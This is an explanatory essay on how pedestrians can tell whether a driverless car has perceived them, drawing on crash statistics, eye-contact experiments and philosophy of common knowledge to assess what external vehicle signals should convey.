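# How people can tell whether an autonomous vehicle has perceived them, and what control this gives them

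## What control means for people who are subject to a machine's decisions

An automated vehicle drives itself for all or part of a trip. Some now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat, and people walking and cycling on the same streets have to deal with them as they would with any other car. Suppose a person wants to cross a residential street at a corner with no signal or painted crossing, and a car is coming at 30 miles an hour. If a human were driving, the person could look through the windscreen and perhaps catch the driver's eye or get a nod before deciding whether to walk or wait. With the driver's seat empty, the person has to decide before finding out whether the car will slow down.

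Autonomous vehicles are usually classified by a scale of levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, explains the scale in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, a human driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. A Level 3 car can drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision within its specified conditions, so the driver's seat can be empty. Level 5, which would cover all conditions, does not exist yet. Most driverless cars that an American pedestrian is likely to meet are Level 4 robotaxis from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. Robotaxis are everyday technology in about a dozen big cities,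 according to Domonoske's report for the US broadcaster NPR, *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026).

One proposed replacement for the driver's face is an external interface (eHMI, for external human-machine interface, in the research literature), which uses lights, displays, sounds or projections to communicate with people outside the vehicle. It can signal that the vehicle is driving itself (a status message), that the vehicle has perceived a person (a detection message), or what the vehicle will do next, such as move off or yield (an intent message). To yield is to slow or stop so that someone else can go first. Every vehicle also gives movement cues through its speed, braking and position, whether or not anyone designed them as signals.

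### Users, operators and decision subjects

The passenger in a robotaxi is a user, because she ordered the ride and could have taken the bus. The company that runs the fleet, together with its remote staff, is the operator. The person at the corner is a decision subject, meaning someone who is affected by a system's decisions but neither operates the system nor chose to use it. She can opt out only by staying off the street.

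*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which uses an imagined robotaxi service as its example, groups passengers, pedestrians, residents, taxi drivers and some of the workers who build the system as "autonomy risk-bearers". The paper divides what these people may lose into rational control (forming true beliefs and their own preferences, giving informed consent) and physical control (being able to stop or avoid the vehicle if it malfunctions). Physical control requires enough time, knowledge and skill, and controls within reach. A pedestrian has no brake pedal and usually cannot contact the operator while the car is approaching, so it helps to ask what other control she could have, and when.

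### Four kinds of control

A person can predict the car's decision if, before committing herself, she has good reason to expect it to yield or to drive on. That reason might come from the car's braking, a signal, or general knowledge of how cars of that make behave.

A pedestrian needs time, as well as information to act on, to adjust to a car's decision. Crossing a lane 3.5 metres wide takes 2.5 seconds at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, and a car at a steady 30 miles an hour covers about 34 metres in that time. Someone who walks at 0.9 metres a second needs nearly four seconds, during which the car covers 52 metres. A signal that becomes legible only at 20 metres, however accurate, is therefore useless to anyone who wants to cross ahead of a car that has not already begun to slow, though it may still stop them from stepping out.

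A pedestrian could influence the car's decision by raising a hand or moving to the edge of the kerb. Her presence always affects the car's plan to some extent, but she can't use that influence on purpose unless she knows what the car responds to. Domonoske ordered a Waymo in Los Angeles and watched it stop in the middle of an intersection, where it blocked a construction crew's truck. A worker in a reflective vest shouted and waved at it, but it didn't respond for about four minutes. Domonoske couldn't move it either, even though she was the user. An opinion piece on Streetsblog, a news site about street policy, asks regulators to test whether people with legitimate authority, such as police officers, can reliably override a robotaxi's normal behaviour. Nobody would give every passer-by the same power, because some would use it to stop cars for fun, so an ordinary pedestrian's influence will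 probably stay limited even in a well-designed system.

She could also contest the decision afterwards by finding out why the car acted as it did, getting the fault corrected and claiming compensation. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can fail under English law. If a human employee injures someone by driving carelessly, the employer is also liable, even if it was not at fault. A machine is not a legal person, so it cannot commit the civil wrong on which the employer's liability depends. The victim then has to prove that the product was defective or that a company was negligent. This is harder when the software is complex and its behaviour may have changed since sale, so the victim may go uncompensated.

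Contesting a vehicle's decision happens too late to help someone cross the road. The first three kinds of control all depend on what the person can find out in a few seconds about what is happening inside the vehicle. Asking whether it has seen them involves several separate questions.

### From detection to common knowledge

Between a person standing at the kerb and a crossing that both sides handle well lies a chain of steps:

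1. The vehicle's sensors detect something.
2. The software classifies it as a person.
3. The software tracks the person from moment to moment and predicts where they will go.
4. The vehicle's plan allows for the person.
5. The vehicle acts on the plan: it brakes, steers or carries on.
6. The person learns of this.
7. Each side knows that the other knows.

Steps 1 to 5 follow the engineering. Burton and colleagues describe an automated driving system as components for sensing (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses), understanding, decision and action. Any step can fail after the earlier ones have succeeded. In their example of classification, the software may put the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the first, it may give the same object a 26% chance of being a person and a 67% chance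 of being a road sign. The sensors detected something in both frames, so a lamp that lit up at step 1 would have stayed on, reassuring the person looking at it even when the software judged them more likely to be a road sign.

Success at step 4 doesn't mean that the car will stop, either. The car's plan can account for a pedestrian by predicting that she will wait, in which case the car drives past her. Before she walks, she needs something close to an assurance that the car will yield to her, and knowing that it has perceived her isn't enough.

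Ordinary crossings can go wrong without step 7. Suppose that a driver sees a pedestrian and slows to let her cross. She doesn't realise that he has seen her, so she waits. He takes this to mean that she is letting him pass, and accelerates just as she decides that he slowed for her. Although each knew where the other was, neither knew what the other knew.

David Lewis gave the classic account of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). On his analysis, a fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A meets three conditions: everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds, A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds, and A indicates the fact to everyone. A "indicates" something to people if having reason to believe that A holds thereby gives them reason to believe that thing too. If they also have grounds to trust each other's reasoning,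 one public event is enough to produce an endless series (I know, you know that I know, I know that you know that I know) without anyone having to think it through.

Eye contact can be such an event, where A is the meeting of two gazes. Driver and pedestrian both have reason to believe that their gazes have met, since each is looking at the other's eyes. Because eye contact requires both people to look, it also indicates to each that the other has reason to believe this, and it indicates to both that each has noticed the other. This achieves step 7 in a fraction of a second, without equipment. How often pedestrians actually make eye contact with drivers is a separate, empirical question. On Lewis's analysis, eye contact makes it common knowledge only that two people have noticed each other, not who will go first. A driver can look straight at a pedestrian and keep going, so people also need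 a wave, a visible drop in speed, or a shared rule to establish who will yield.

This carries over to a machine if "know" is given a functional meaning rather than the one it has for people: the software has registered the person, a signal depends on that registration, and the person has good reason to think so. A lamp can meet these conditions, which gets the person to step 6 but not to step 7, because a lit lamp doesn't ensure that the software has registered her reading it. Step 7 hardly matters if the car has stopped and will wait as long as it takes, but it matters a good deal if the car's plan depends on whether she starts to walk.

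### Why anyone would owe her the information

The information is useful to pedestrians for these reasons. A stronger claim is that they have a right to it, or at least that whoever puts the car on the road has a duty to provide it.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people need to understand the rules by which institutions such as employers and public agencies make decisions about them. They need this because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to further those interests within the institution. If they know the rules beforehand, they can act accordingly, and an explanation afterwards lets them challenge a mistake.

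A person at a street corner has no application to revise and no official to address, as she might at a benefits office, and the whole encounter lasts a few seconds. The forward-looking half transfers best: a person who is affected by others' decisions and can't simply leave should be able to adjust her own conduct in light of them. She can learn some of what she needs before she meets the car. The Streetsblog piece proposes a plain-language "safety contract" that tells road users how robotaxis behave around cyclists, school buses, blocked lanes and so on. She has to learn the rest at the kerb, because she can't tell from a published rule whether step 2 has just succeeded.

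In a 2020 report, experts appointed by the European Commission asked that automated vehicles "protect and promote human beings' capacity to decide about their movements". Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, find three dimensions of autonomy in this request: self-determination of driving decisions, freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and the capacity to influence public deliberation about transport. They frame the first around drivers and operators, who decide when to overtake, turn or stop.

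But the European wording refers to human beings, and a pedestrian also makes decisions about her movements. Whether to cross now or after the next car is as much a tactical decision as whether to overtake. The mobility dimension applies to her too, because someone who gives up walking to the shops when she can't tell what the cars on her street will do has lost some mobility, even if no car ever hits her. Santoni de Sio and Fossa also warn that bypassing individual decisions by technical means may hand them to designers and manufacturers who have no right or special competence to make them. A car that determines who goes first without signalling this to the other person is a small example.

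In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander discuss the argument for introducing automated vehicles as soon as they are slightly safer than ordinary ones, which by one estimate would mean 500,000 fewer road deaths over fifty years than under a cautious policy. They worry that this total hides how the risk is distributed. New vehicles can reduce overall risk while shifting some of it from passengers to, for example, pedestrians, who have not agreed to this. The developer who makes the trade-off isn't personally exposed to the result. Menon and Alexander conclude that developers must tell the public about such choices, so that if a design puts passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', both groups know.

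They also concede the obvious reply that nobody consented to the risk from human drivers either. This seems right, and it answers the simplest version of the complaint, but two objections remain. A pedestrian can look at a human driver through the windscreen, and she has a lifetime's experience of what people are like. And if she is owed enough information to decide how to act, the fact that human drivers sometimes failed to give it doesn't justify building cars that never do. If she is owed only what she had before, the case for replacing eye contact depends on how much it ever gave her.

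A signal at the kerb doesn't make up for the lack of consent. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern* allows that where the people affected cannot feasibly give informed consent, trustworthy regulators may give it for them. That could settle whether the cars may be on the street, but it doesn't help a person who has to cross in the next ten seconds.

### If the car reliably avoids people

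One could argue that a car that never hits anyone doesn't need to tell people it has perceived them. Lift doors reopen when a hand is in the way, and nobody asks for a lamp to confirm that the sensor has detected the hand. On this view, people need cars that stop, messages are clutter, and a wrong message could lead someone to cross who would otherwise have waited.

This objection is serious and partly correct. If a vehicle always yielded to everyone who might want to cross, and people knew this, a detection message in each encounter would add almost nothing. A slow shuttle that halts for anything in its path comes close to this. But reliability helps a person to plan only if she knows about it and can tell that the car in front of her is reliable. The objection therefore removes the need for a detection message by assuming that she has other information, perhaps from a status message and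 the car's reputation.

A record of collisions also doesn't distinguish between avoiding people and yielding to them. A car avoids a pedestrian if it drives past while she waits, or if it brakes hard after she misreads it and steps out. Both count as successes, even though she didn't get to make a sensible choice about crossing in either case.

Designers also can't simply make cars cautious enough to yield to everyone. Menon and Alexander point out that more sensitive detection reduces the risk of missing an object but increases the risk of erratic driving, since the car may brake for a "phantom" and cause a different collision. Designers must balance these risks, so the reliability of real vehicles is a matter of degree, and figures for it now exist.

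### What the crash figures show

The best independent crash figures come from IIHS researchers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026 preprint) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. In those years, companies had to report far more trivial bumps than human drivers did (US regulators brought the thresholds closer together in June 2025). The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can make the same comparison for its competitors.

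The result for pedestrians is much weaker because it rests on one crash. Waymo's own safety page has more data, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and counts crashes that hurt someone.

| Other party | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) | Waymo: injury crashes | Number expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 7 | 93 |
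| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 8 | 43 |

All three of Teoh and colleagues' intervals include 1, so their data can't rule out that the cars do no better than people for these groups. Waymo's figures can, and they show a very large reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, 93%, though its size depends on the benchmark. Waymo's 93 expected crashes imply about 0.34 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' human drivers hit pedestrians about 0.08 times per million miles. Waymo reasonably adjusts for injuries not reported to the police and weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Applying the lower rate to Waymo's mileage gives about 23 expected crashes, so Waymo's seven actual crashes would be a reduction of roughly 70%. This calculation is crude because the cities and definitions differ, but it still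 shows an advantage for Waymo's cars.

Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a deployment "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. This caveat also matters to a pedestrian at the kerb because she faces a particular driver, not the average one, and can sometimes see that he is looking at his phone.

Some invented numbers show how much a pedestrian gains from checking whether a driver has noticed her. Suppose that one human driver in 100 has failed to notice her, and that the machine fails in one encounter in 1,000. If looking at the human driver exposes 95 of every 100 inattentive drivers, and she waits for those, her chance of stepping out in front of someone who hasn't noticed her falls to one in 2,000, half the machine's figure. If looking exposes fewer than 90 in 100, as could easily happen with glare on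 the windscreen, the machine is safer. A detection message on the machine that stayed dark in only half of its failures would also reduce her risk to one in 2,000, provided that she looked for the message and didn't fall into overtrust, which means relying on a system or its signal more than its reliability warrants.

So a fleet average is good evidence about which kind of car a city should prefer, and it gives a pedestrian some reason to be less afraid. But she can't use it to determine whether she is in one of the rare encounters in which the car has failed to perceive her. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern* notes that software could put some pedestrians at greater risk than others if its training data don't represent the local population, so the average may not even describe people like her.

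Pedestrians' caution is part of the reason there were only seven crashes. People mostly still hang back when they can't tell whether a car has seen them. Nobody has measured the crash rate for pedestrians who have read that the cars are 93% safer and walk out because of it.

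## Find out which cues people use with human drivers

Before designers can replace the cues that pedestrians take from human drivers, they need to know what those cues are. Most people would name eye contact, which road safety bodies tell pedestrians to seek and which pedestrians readily mention when asked about crossing. Interviews are an unreliable guide, though, because people are poor at reporting how they made a decision that took a second or two. A designer who relied on them might replace a cue that hardly anyone uses and miss one that everyone relies on. Researchers have therefore also counted signals at real junctions, tested what people can see through a windscreen, tracked eye movements, varied the driver's gaze and removed the driver. These methods seem to give conflicting answers, mostly because they measure different things.

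### Counting signals at junctions

The most direct method is to stand at a junction and write down what people do. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how interACT, a European research project on automated vehicles, did this in Leeds, Athens and Munich. The team chose places without traffic lights or zebra crossings, where drivers and pedestrians had to work out between themselves who went first. Two observers at each site used an app to record gestures, looking, horns, headlights, braking and stepping out, while cameras filmed from above.

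In 989 pedestrian interactions, fewer than 4% of pedestrians and 3% of drivers made a hand or head gesture. Honking and flashing lights occurred in only 1% of interactions. The results hardly differed between the three cities. Pedestrians seemed to cross once they had worked out that the vehicle was yielding, and about a fifth of them, whom the researchers questioned afterwards, gave answers consistent with this.

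So nods and waves are rare. The count is weaker evidence about eye contact, because an observer on the pavement can see which way a head is pointing but not whether two people's gazes met. However, only 72% of pedestrians looked towards the vehicle as they crossed, so the other 28% can't have been making eye contact then, though they may have looked earlier.

The 3 per cent average also doesn't show when the roughly 30 drivers out of 989 gestured. If those were the only encounters in which nobody knew who should go first, gestures matter more than the percentage suggests. Anyone repeating the exercise at a new site should record the car's speed and whether priority was clear, and report the unclear cases separately.

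### What people can see through a windscreen

A pedestrian can't use a driver's gaze if she can't see it. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, photographed a car from adult eye height at six distances between 5 and 30 metres and in nine kinds of light, including sunshine, glare, tree shadow and night. In one online experiment, 180 people said whether there was a driver in the photographs. In another, 180 people said whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera. Both groups could also answer that they couldn't see.

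People answered "I can't see" 71% of the time when asked about the driver's presence and 87% of the time when asked about his gaze. Those who did judge his gaze were right only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table lists the gaze results alongside the time a car takes to cover the remaining distance at a steady speed.

| Distance to the car | "I can't see" where the driver is looking | Time left at 5 mph | At 10 mph | At 20 mph | At 30 mph |
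|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 60% | 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| 15 m | 91% | 6.7 s | 3.4 s | 1.7 s | 1.1 s |

Crossing one lane takes about 2.5 seconds at an ordinary walking pace. A pedestrian who wants to cross ahead of a car going 20 or 30 miles an hour therefore has to decide long before she can see where the driver is looking. AlAdawy and colleagues estimate that at 25 miles an hour, more than 99% of pedestrians would have started crossing before they could see the driver or tell where he was looking.

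The distances may be somewhat pessimistic. A person standing in the street can adjust to a dark interior better than a camera can, and a turning head is easier to notice than a still one. The argument also applies only to cars that keep moving. If a car has stopped five metres away, the pedestrian can look for as long as she likes, and even with a photograph, people said they could make out the driver's gaze in 40% of the answers at that distance.

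The same experiments measured how much people overestimate what they can see. Beforehand, 66% of participants said they try to make eye contact at crossings without lights, and 79% believed pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. After viewing a dozen photographs, 53% believed this.

### Tracking both people's eyes

Most eye-tracking studies in traffic have followed only one of the two people involved, so they show who seeks eye contact but not whether the other person returns it. Onkhar (2020), in *Algorithmic detection of eye contact in driver-pedestrian interactions*, cites a study by Sucha and colleagues in which 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact but only 34% of drivers did. If both figures describe the same kind of encounter, the pedestrian and driver can have made eye contact in at most 34% of cases, or about 29% if each looked independently of the other.

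In *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021) measured eye contact by tracking the driver's and the pedestrian's eyes at the same time. Thirty participants played pedestrians in front of a car parked indoors, with an experimenter in the driver's seat. The researchers counted eye contact whenever each person's gaze came within four degrees of the other's eyes. Contact lasted a little under a second when participants stood at an imaginary kerb and about 2.4 seconds when they walked across. Onkhar's thesis, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, gives medians of only about half a second at the kerb and 1.2 to 1.4 seconds while crossing, so the durations depend heavily on how researchers define contact.

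The experiment shows that a machine can detect eye contact and that a deliberate exchange of glances takes about a second. Because participants were told to look at the driver, who was trying to look back, it can't show how often pedestrians and drivers make eye contact in the street, which a designer would most like to know. In an outdoor pilot test, the pedestrian's eye tracker worked poorly, probably because of infrared light from the sun. Glare on the windscreen also hid the driver.

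### Experiments on the effect of a look

Even if eye contact is uncommon, it might change what people do when it happens. For *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues showed 1,835 people animated videos of a small car approaching at 13 km/h (8 miles an hour). Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. In most of the videos, the car braked, stopped for about five seconds and drove off. The driver turned his head towards the viewer at different moments, or not at all.

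When the car stopped, 31% of people were holding the key if the driver hadn't yet looked at them, compared with 50% if he had started looking as the car began to brake. Their feeling of safety rose more when he started looking as the car began to brake than when he had been looking since it first appeared. If he looked away as the car stopped, people felt less safe than if he had never looked. They apparently took the turn of his head as a sign of what he would do next.

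The car's movement still mattered more. When the car didn't slow down, eye contact had little effect, and when it drove off, people released the key within a fraction of a second. But they released it later if the driver kept looking at them as he pulled away, so a look can leave someone feeling safe in front of a moving car. In the videos without eye contact, 15–20% of answers still reported it.

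The set-up probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers advertised the job as "Eye contact in traffic", they asked about eye contact after every video, and the narrow field of view made the driver look closer than he would from the kerb. But the comparison was fairer than in many earlier studies, because the driver who didn't make eye contact looked straight ahead, whereas other researchers had used drivers who were asleep or reading a newspaper.

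Two experiments with cyclists suggest that the effect depends on having time to look. In *Blinded windows and empty driver seats*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and colleagues (2022) showed people still images of a car about to cross their cycle path, where they had right of way, and asked them to choose between braking and pedalling on. The driver was visible, absent or hidden behind blacked-out windows. In the first experiment, with 1,260 people, changing the windows and driver's seat altered the share who braked by less than one percentage point on average. Bringing the collision 0.2 seconds closer altered it by six points. The experiment showed no consistent effect of eye contact.

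The second experiment, with 1,086 people, also asked them after each image what they had noticed about the car. This time blacked-out windows added five points to the braking rate. An empty seat also made people brake more, unless the car displayed the word "GO". Eye contact led 8% to 11% more people to keep pedalling, except in a scene where the driver was hard to see. Participants took over five seconds to answer, compared with just over one second in the first experiment. A cyclist approaching a moving car doesn't have five seconds to study it, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to that situation, while the second is probably more useful for encounters with a waiting car.

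A pedestrian's gaze also affects drivers. In a field experiment at a pedestrian crossing by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015), significantly more drivers stopped when a pedestrian looked them in the eyes than when the pedestrian looked above their heads, according to AlAdawy and colleagues. Ren and colleagues (2016) measured the speed of approaching cars and found that drivers braked earlier for staged pedestrians who sought eye contact, according to Onkhar and colleagues (2021).

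However, according to the same paper, an older experiment by Katz and colleagues (1975) found that drivers yielded more often to pedestrians who stepped out without looking at them. (The 2022 paper by largely the same group lists this experiment among those that found the opposite, but the 2021 account is more specific.) This finding makes sense if drivers expect pedestrians who have seen them to take care of themselves, but know they have to brake for those who haven't.

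### Studies that removed the driver or his attention

Most field studies of driverless cars have been Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person drives a car that participants believe is driverless. Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2017) put a dummy steering wheel on the left of a right-hand-drive car, so that the person who seemed to be driving could look at the pedestrian, talk on the phone or read a newspaper. According to the summary in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues, 2018), all 13 participants were willing to cross when they had eye contact, while most said they were unwilling if the driver was inattentive or missing.

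Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues measured behaviour as well as stated willingness. On a closed road in Delft, 24 people each met a car 20 times. In some runs, the person in the driver's seat read a newspaper while a passenger steered with a joystick. For safety, participants did not walk into the road. Instead, they stepped back from the kerb at the last moment they would still have crossed, and the researchers measured how far away the car was.

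Participants stepped back when the car was almost the same distance away, whether the person behind the wheel watched the road or read a newspaper. When the car came from the left under joystick control, the average distance measured by satellite positioning was 23.5 metres with the attentive driver and 23.9 metres with the newspaper reader. Reported stress didn't differ significantly either. Yet 19 of the 20 participants who had noticed the newspaper said at the end that it had influenced their decision, and six of them said they had stepped back earlier.

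With so few participants and a spread of six to eight metres in their results, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a metre or two. People also made their decision when the car was about 20 metres away, almost always before it began to slow, and at that distance they could hardly have seen the driver's eyes. The result is good evidence that a driver's inattention matters little when someone is judging a gap in moving traffic, but it doesn't show whether the same people would have walked in front of the car once it had slowed to a crawl.

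Merat and colleagues describe a virtual reality study of the same question by the interACT team, in which participants crossed between two cars. The second car approached at 30 miles an hour with an attentive driver, a driver looking down, or nobody in the driver's seat. A check at the end confirmed that participants could see who was in the car. Crossing behaviour was the same in all three conditions, but participants gave higher ratings on questionnaires about perceived behavioural control and perceived risk when the car had an attentive driver.

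In social psychology, perceived behavioural control is how far someone feels able to carry out an action. Here the attentive driver made people feel more able to manage the crossing. The result for risk is harder to interpret, because Merat and colleagues don't explain whether higher scores meant more risk or less. The virtual driver couldn't respond to participants' looks or gestures, so he gave them no more actual influence than an empty seat. Their feeling of control probably came from experience on real streets, where they can appeal to an attentive driver if the crossing goes wrong.

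This finding matters for judging driverless cars because a test that measured only when people cross would have found no loss. Faas and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Onkhar and colleagues (2022), reported a similar result. Their 65 participants felt safer in front of a car whose driver made eye contact than in front of one whose driver was reading a newspaper or one with blacked-out windows, but they did not start to cross at significantly different times.

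People may not notice that a car has no driver. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024), 37 cyclists rode repeatedly past a car moving at about 10 km/h. In half the encounters, the driver wore a costume that made him look like an empty seat. After four passes without any instructions, only 11 cyclists (30%) mentioned that the driver had sometimes seemed to be missing, though others may have noticed without saying so.

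Then the researchers told the cyclists what to look for. The cyclists now judged correctly whether the car had a driver 93% of the time, and they wrongly reported a driver about as often as they missed one. This is consistent with the windscreen photographs, because the cyclists could wait until they were close before answering. Checking also took more of their attention. In the last ten seconds before passing, they spent 45% of the time looking at the car, up from 27%, and they slowed down slightly more.

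A pedestrian who sees nobody behind the glass may be looking at a driverless car, or a reflection may be hiding the driver. In an experiment by Hensch and colleagues (2020), cited by Berge and colleagues, 79% of participants correctly said that a car had no driver, but only 52% recognised a driver who was there.

### Why people's accounts differ from their behaviour

Two thirds of people say that they seek eye contact, but in studies of actual crossings, pedestrians rely on the car's movement. One explanation is that people misremember. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian looks towards the windscreen, sees the car slow down and concludes that her look stopped it. She then remembers seeing the driver, when she only inferred from the braking that he had seen her.

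People's answers also depend on how and when they are asked. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues asked participants after every encounter what they had taken into account. Participants mentioned 736 factors, including the car's speed 240 times, its distance 204 times and eye contact or the lack of it only 28 times. In the newspaper condition, the newspaper accounted for 33 of 141 factors. The figure of 19 out of 20 came from a final questionnaire that asked directly whether the driver's other activity had influenced them. An interviewer should ask an open question straight after the crossing and not mention eye contact unless the participant does.

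I doubt that misremembering explains everything, though.

 

Most crossings counted at a junction are easy, whereas someone asked about eye contact probably thinks of the awkward ones. Questionnaires also measure feelings of safety and control, which can change even when crossing times stay the same. People can also truthfully say that they look at drivers even if they seldom see the drivers' eyes, because looking at a driver has uses even when they can't see anything.

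### Three functions of eye contact

The first function of the driver's gaze is to confirm to a pedestrian that the driver has seen her. Distance, glare and speed can all make the gaze hard to see. She can often do without it, because a driver who brakes for no other apparent reason has probably noticed her. Dey and Terken (2017), whom AlAdawy and colleagues cite, suggest that pedestrians look for the driver's eyes only when the car behaves differently from what they expected. When the driver's seat is empty, pedestrians lose this confirmation in just those cases.

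Pedestrians also look at drivers to ask them for priority. AlAdawy and colleagues distinguish looking to see from looking to communicate. Looking to communicate can work even when reflections on the windscreen hide the driver, because the driver can still see the pedestrian's face. This largely explains why people keep looking at drivers they can't see.

*Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2022) is a survey that treats these two functions separately.

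*Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* surveyed 462 pedestrians, 279 cyclists and 202 kick scooter riders on how often they would seek eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and how often they would seek it to decide whether to cross. All three groups wanted eye contact less when the person in an automated car was neither driving nor watching the road. The encounters were imagined, but the answers suggest that people seek eye contact less when they think nobody in the car will respond to it.

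A driverless car could still respond to such a request, because its cameras may pick up a turned head or a step towards the kerb. It may not need to see the person's eyes. According to the 2021 paper by Onkhar and colleagues, Schmidt and Färber (2009) found that people watching traffic videos could accurately predict whether pedestrians would cross, even with the pedestrians' heads hidden.

The third function is to put the driver under an obligation. A driver who knows that a pedestrian is looking at him may find it harder to drive past her. The experiment by Guéguen and colleagues helps to separate this from a request, because the pedestrian faced the traffic in both conditions and only the target of the gaze changed. Hitchhiking is a clearer case. Snyder and colleagues (1974) found that drivers stopped more often for hitchhikers who sought eye contact. A driver doesn't need to stop for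 a hitchhiker to avoid a collision, and no priority rule requires it, so the look must have worked through social pressure.

Staring puts no such pressure on software. A pedestrian loses nothing by this if the car yields whenever it should, and she may well be better off with a car that gives way to everyone than with drivers who give way to people bold enough to stare at them. But if the car goes whenever she hesitates, she can't shame it into waiting. She could step out and force it to brake, as the pedestrians in the experiment by Katz and colleagues did, whether or not they meant to, but this is dangerous.

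Each of these functions needs a different replacement. A signal that the car has perceived her can replace the first, but it doesn't make her request any more effective. To replace the second, the car has to respond to something she can do on purpose, and she has to know what that is. The third needs a rule about when the car must yield and someone to enforce it.

### Slow and ambiguous encounters

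All three functions matter most when cars are moving slowly and priority is unclear. Preliminary results from interACT's video and lidar recordings show that drivers who let pedestrians cross were mostly already travelling well below the speed limit, often in congestion or in a queue from nearby traffic lights. Giving way therefore delayed them little. Focus groups by Liu and colleagues (2020), cited in *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle*, identified similar situations: roads without signals, vehicles that are standing, turning or reversing, and places where the priority rules aren't clear.

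At low speed, the driver is close enough for a pedestrian to see, and they have time to exchange looks. The pedestrian can also learn less from the car's movement. When a car slows from 30 miles an hour to 15, she can see that the driver has changed plans, but the driver of a car creeping along at 5 may be yielding, looking for an address or following the queue. A stationary car gives no movement cue about when it will start. The driver may have stopped for her, for a passenger or for something on the far side of the car that she can't see.

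Another interACT simulation shows how many people reach that point. Merat and colleagues report that in trials where the approaching car slowed down, 51% of crossings began before it started to brake, 18% while it was braking and 31% after it had stopped. People in the first group had judged the gap and crossed, so a driver's face could have added little. Those who waited for a complete stop had to decide whether the car would stay stopped.

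A team that wants to know what people lose with its own vehicle should therefore start with those encounters. At a junction where cars queue, or a kerb where they pick up passengers, it can film how human drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first, question the pedestrians as soon as they have crossed, and check from the kerb whether the driver's face was visible. It should then repeat the encounters with the driver's seat apparently empty, and measure when people cross, how long they wait, whether they give up and how much control they feel they have.

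## Decide what the person needs to be told

A driverless car has stopped near a kerb where a woman is waiting to cross. It could display that it is driving itself, that it has perceived her, that it is about to move off, or that she should walk. She would have trouble reading all four messages in the few seconds she has, so the car's designers have to work out which would tell her something she doesn't already know and change what she does.

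### The question that each message answers

A status message explains why nobody is in the driver's seat. Someone who sees an empty seat in a moving car might otherwise wonder whether the driver has collapsed or the handbrake has failed. The message also lets her use what she knows about driverless cars, such as how they behave at zebra crossings. But it looks the same whether or not the car is about to stop, so it tells her nothing about this encounter.

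A detection message answers "Has it noticed me?" and leaves her to guess what the car will do about it.

An intent message indicates what the car will do next, such as stop, drive on, or move off after a stop. A person who receives it may still not know whether the car is stopping for her or how long it will wait.

A pedestrian who gets an instruction, such as a walking figure or a spoken "cross", learns what to do but not why. She can't tell whether the instruction allows for a cyclist coming up on the far side of the car.

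Researchers don't always keep these messages separate. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), which explores whether AI models can stand in for study participants, includes a display of animated eyes on the front of a car. Eyes turned towards the pedestrian mean that the car has detected her and that it is safe to cross, while eyes turned away mean that she should wait. The display therefore can't show that the car has detected her but is going to drive on.

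### Perceiving someone and yielding to her

A car often perceives a pedestrian but doesn't stop for her, and a lit detection lamp would still be accurate in these cases. The car may predict that she will wait, it may have a green light, or she may have stepped out too late. At 30 miles an hour, a car needs about 13 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road, and several times that on ice, so it could perceive her at 10 metres and still hit her.

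A car can also stop without having perceived her. Suppose it has stopped for a man crossing from the other side, and a parked van hides her from its sensors. She sees the stationary car and starts to walk. Once the man is clear, the car may drive on. A sign that read "stopping" would have been accurate here too, but she needed to know that the car was yielding to her and would keep doing so until she had crossed.

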